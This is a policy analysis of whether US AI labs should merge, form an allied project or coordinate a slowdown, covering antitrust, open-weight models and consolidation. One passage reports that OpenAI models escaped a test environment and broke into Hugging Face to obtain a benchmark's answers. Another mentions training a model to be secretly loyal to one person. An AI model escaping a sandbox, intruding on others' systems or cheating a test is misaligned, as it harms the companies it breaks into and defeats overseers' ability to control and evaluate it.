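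Forethought doubts that merging the US labs would gain much time. China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying harder to steal American models. It might also blockade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. The merged US project might become slow and bureaucratic, which would shorten its lead. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it hard to pause the project at the critical moment.

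Forethought mainly objects that a single project would concentrate power. With no rival labs, few outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct, such as training a model to be secretly loyal to one person. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models to everyone else, and would work more closely with the government than any one of several labs would. These conditions would make it easier for a small group to seize control of the country.

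Designers could try to limit that power. Forethought suggests a project that only trains and tests the basic model, while many private companies adapt it and sell access. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no side on whether the labs should merge, but proposes safeguards in case they do. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to block the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

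Officials can withdraw safeguards such as a board created by Congress, which works only while the government respects its authority. A rival lab doesn't need the project's permission to exist. Forethought has seen no convincing account of what would stop a project with enormous power from ignoring its own checks. However, a government determined enough to ignore the board might also find ways to control several private labs.

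Much of the disagreement is about which danger is greater. Forethought's writers put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 per cent, lower than many in the field do. Someone who put it at 50 per cent might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for less racing between labs. The choice between one project and several also matters less if the government is incompetent, since officials who cannot regulate five labs would probably run one project badly.

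### An allied project

Some proposals would spread control of a single project across several countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recommends a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together, in highly secure facilities. Governments would begin with a pilot, gradually invest more, then bring in the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would be the main incentive to join. Belfield argues that the partnership would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a project owned by one country or by large technology firms.

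Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if there is a serious chance that whoever first builds AGI will end up governing the world, a coalition of democratic governments should lead the first project. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, the arrangement would expire after a set time, and countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty.

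An allied project would make it harder for a president to hand control to a favourite company, because other governments would have to agree. But once it absorbed the remaining projects, US labs would still stop competing to train the largest models. Google and Meta would have about as much to lose as in a purely American merger, and could lobby several governments to stop the allied project.

### Slowing down together

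If the labs could agree to slow down, they might get the main safety benefit of a merger without giving up their independence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate why this is hard with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sides both do badly because neither can trust the other. They write about countries, but the same reasoning applies to labs. The first number in each cell is A's payoff:

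| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. They argue that racing makes a catastrophe more likely for the racer too, and that the winner might not be able to dominate the others. If racing alone is therefore worth 2 instead of 4, each lab does best by holding back when it expects the other to do so. The labs would still need to check on each other, but would have less reason to cheat.

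On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published "Pacing the Frontier", the petition that encouraged Kokotajlo. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask any lab to slow down yet. Nolan reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

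The petition came after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment earlier that month and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. In early September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement in which the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing development.

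On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for labs to slow down now. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes his plan as three escalating steps. In the first, independent evaluators would work inside the labs with much the same access as employees, which would give each lab some assurance that the others were keeping their promises. The second step is coordination among labs in democratic countries, and the third is a global agreement.

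Altman and Musk backed the proposal the same day. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also lists Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as a backer, but notes that the executives endorsed variations on the plan. They could therefore support an industry slowdown and still disagree about which companies should slow down most.

Mark Zuckerberg is notably absent. In July he had argued that giving everyone access to very powerful AI would guard against a few companies and governments controlling it. A pact among leading labs would give those few companies more control. Meta also had a commercial reason for caution, because a slowdown that preserved the labs' current order would keep it behind OpenAI and Anthropic. But its chief scientist had signed the petition, so the company's staff were evidently divided.

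Critics suspect Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He also objects to letting the industry regulate itself. However, Anthropic's lead does not make Amodei's argument wrong, and a slowdown would also reduce the growth that Anthropic's investors were paying for.

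### The antitrust obstacle

Even if the labs trusted each other, an agreement to slow down might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, gives only partial protection. Directors would also have to consider their duties to shareholders, which became a bigger concern for Anthropic when it listed in November.

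Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that can lawfully discuss how fast to develop models could easily go on to discuss prices or customers. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would reduce that risk, because officials would monitor the meetings.

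Regulation would avoid the problem, because labs that obey the same law do not need to agree with each other. Amodei calls rules for all US frontier companies the most effective method, because they would also bind labs that refuse to cooperate. But Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The September accord's signatories can comply with it without slowing down.

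US labs depend on the government whichever way they try to slow down, because an antitrust waiver, a voluntary agreement and a new law would each need officials to decide who takes part and how to measure progress. If officials measured progress by training compute, a lab with efficient methods could keep improving while one that relied on scale had to stop.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models would also complicate a slowdown, because a developer cannot recall them after release. If the leading US labs slowed down, developers of open models in the United States or China would have time to catch up.

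*AI's manifesto war* describes a dispute among technology companies over open models in July 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia organised a letter supporting such models, which Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed. He argued that they give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing, tighter controls on chips and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. He did not support a blanket ban on open weights, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it had "never advocated for a ban".

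OpenAI supported the arguments for open models and for being able to slow AI development. Altman told reporters that his researchers had helped write the July petition, and he reportedly wanted the government, rather than any one company, to decide when to slow down.

Each position suits its holder's business. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train and run models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that free ones could undercut. Both arguments could still be right. Open models make it harder for one lab to dominate because they give customers an alternative, but they also make it harder for the labs together to keep a dangerous capability under control.

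### Consolidation without a government favourite

The number of competing labs could fall even if the government never chose one, most obviously because training costs so much. Belfield calculated in 2024 that OpenAI had used 10,000 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-2, and that another jump of the same size was possible by 2030. He wrote that this would require a data centre with about five gigawatts of power and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, more than any university or start-up could raise. The plans for Stargate and the Abu Dhabi campus have since reached roughly that scale.

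Forethought points out that even when training is expensive, two labs can survive if the market brings in more than twice what it costs to train a frontier model. Suppose training costs each lab $100 billion and customers spend $250 billion in total. Two labs splitting the market equally would each take in $125 billion and make a profit, but three would each take in about $83 billion and lose money. Costs would therefore reduce the field to two labs, regardless of the third's political influence.

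Catching up takes less compute than leading, which helps smaller developers. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek appears to have used about a seventh of GPT-5's training compute for a model that scored almost the same, eight months later. More compute also doesn't guarantee a lead. xAI used over seven times as much for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower. Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but if they are roughly right, a government that gave one lab its rivals' chips could not be sure of getting the best model.

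Some labs depend on competitors for the compute they rent. Google, which supplies Anthropic with compute, could raise its prices or deliver its newest chips to Anthropic later, though this would hurt Google's own investment in the company. If funding ran out, a lab that could no longer pay its cloud bills might sell itself to its supplier. The sale would remove an independent developer, much as a government merger would, and only the antitrust authorities could object.

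Mergers can also keep a lab competitive. When xAI joined SpaceX, the number of frontier developers did not change, but xAI gained a parent that could pay for new data centres and some of the protection that SpaceX's rockets gave Musk in his quarrel with Trump.

### Whose place the large firms protect

Google and Meta could oppose government favours to OpenAI without wanting more competition in general. They lose customers when the government helps a rival or a start-up makes a better product. Their lobbyists could therefore oppose help for a government favourite and also push for rules that keep out newcomers.

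The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this case against pacing. As an example of compliance costs, it says that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter. Few start-ups could pay close to that. A law could avoid some of this harm by applying only to the largest training runs, since a company that can afford one can probably afford an audit.

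The open-weight letter is the best evidence that large firms sometimes protect competition more widely. Newcomers can build on open models without paying for a frontier training run, so they benefit when Nvidia, Google and Microsoft defend those models. But the signatories gave up nothing by signing, and most of them sell chips or cloud services to the newcomers. The signatories might stop supporting open models if those models began to take customers from their own best products.

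Large firms would have much less reason to resist a privilege they shared. If the six companies in the September accord got an antitrust exemption and wrote the safety standards, opposition would come from start-ups, universities and consumer groups, which would have to persuade Congress or the courts without the large firms' help.
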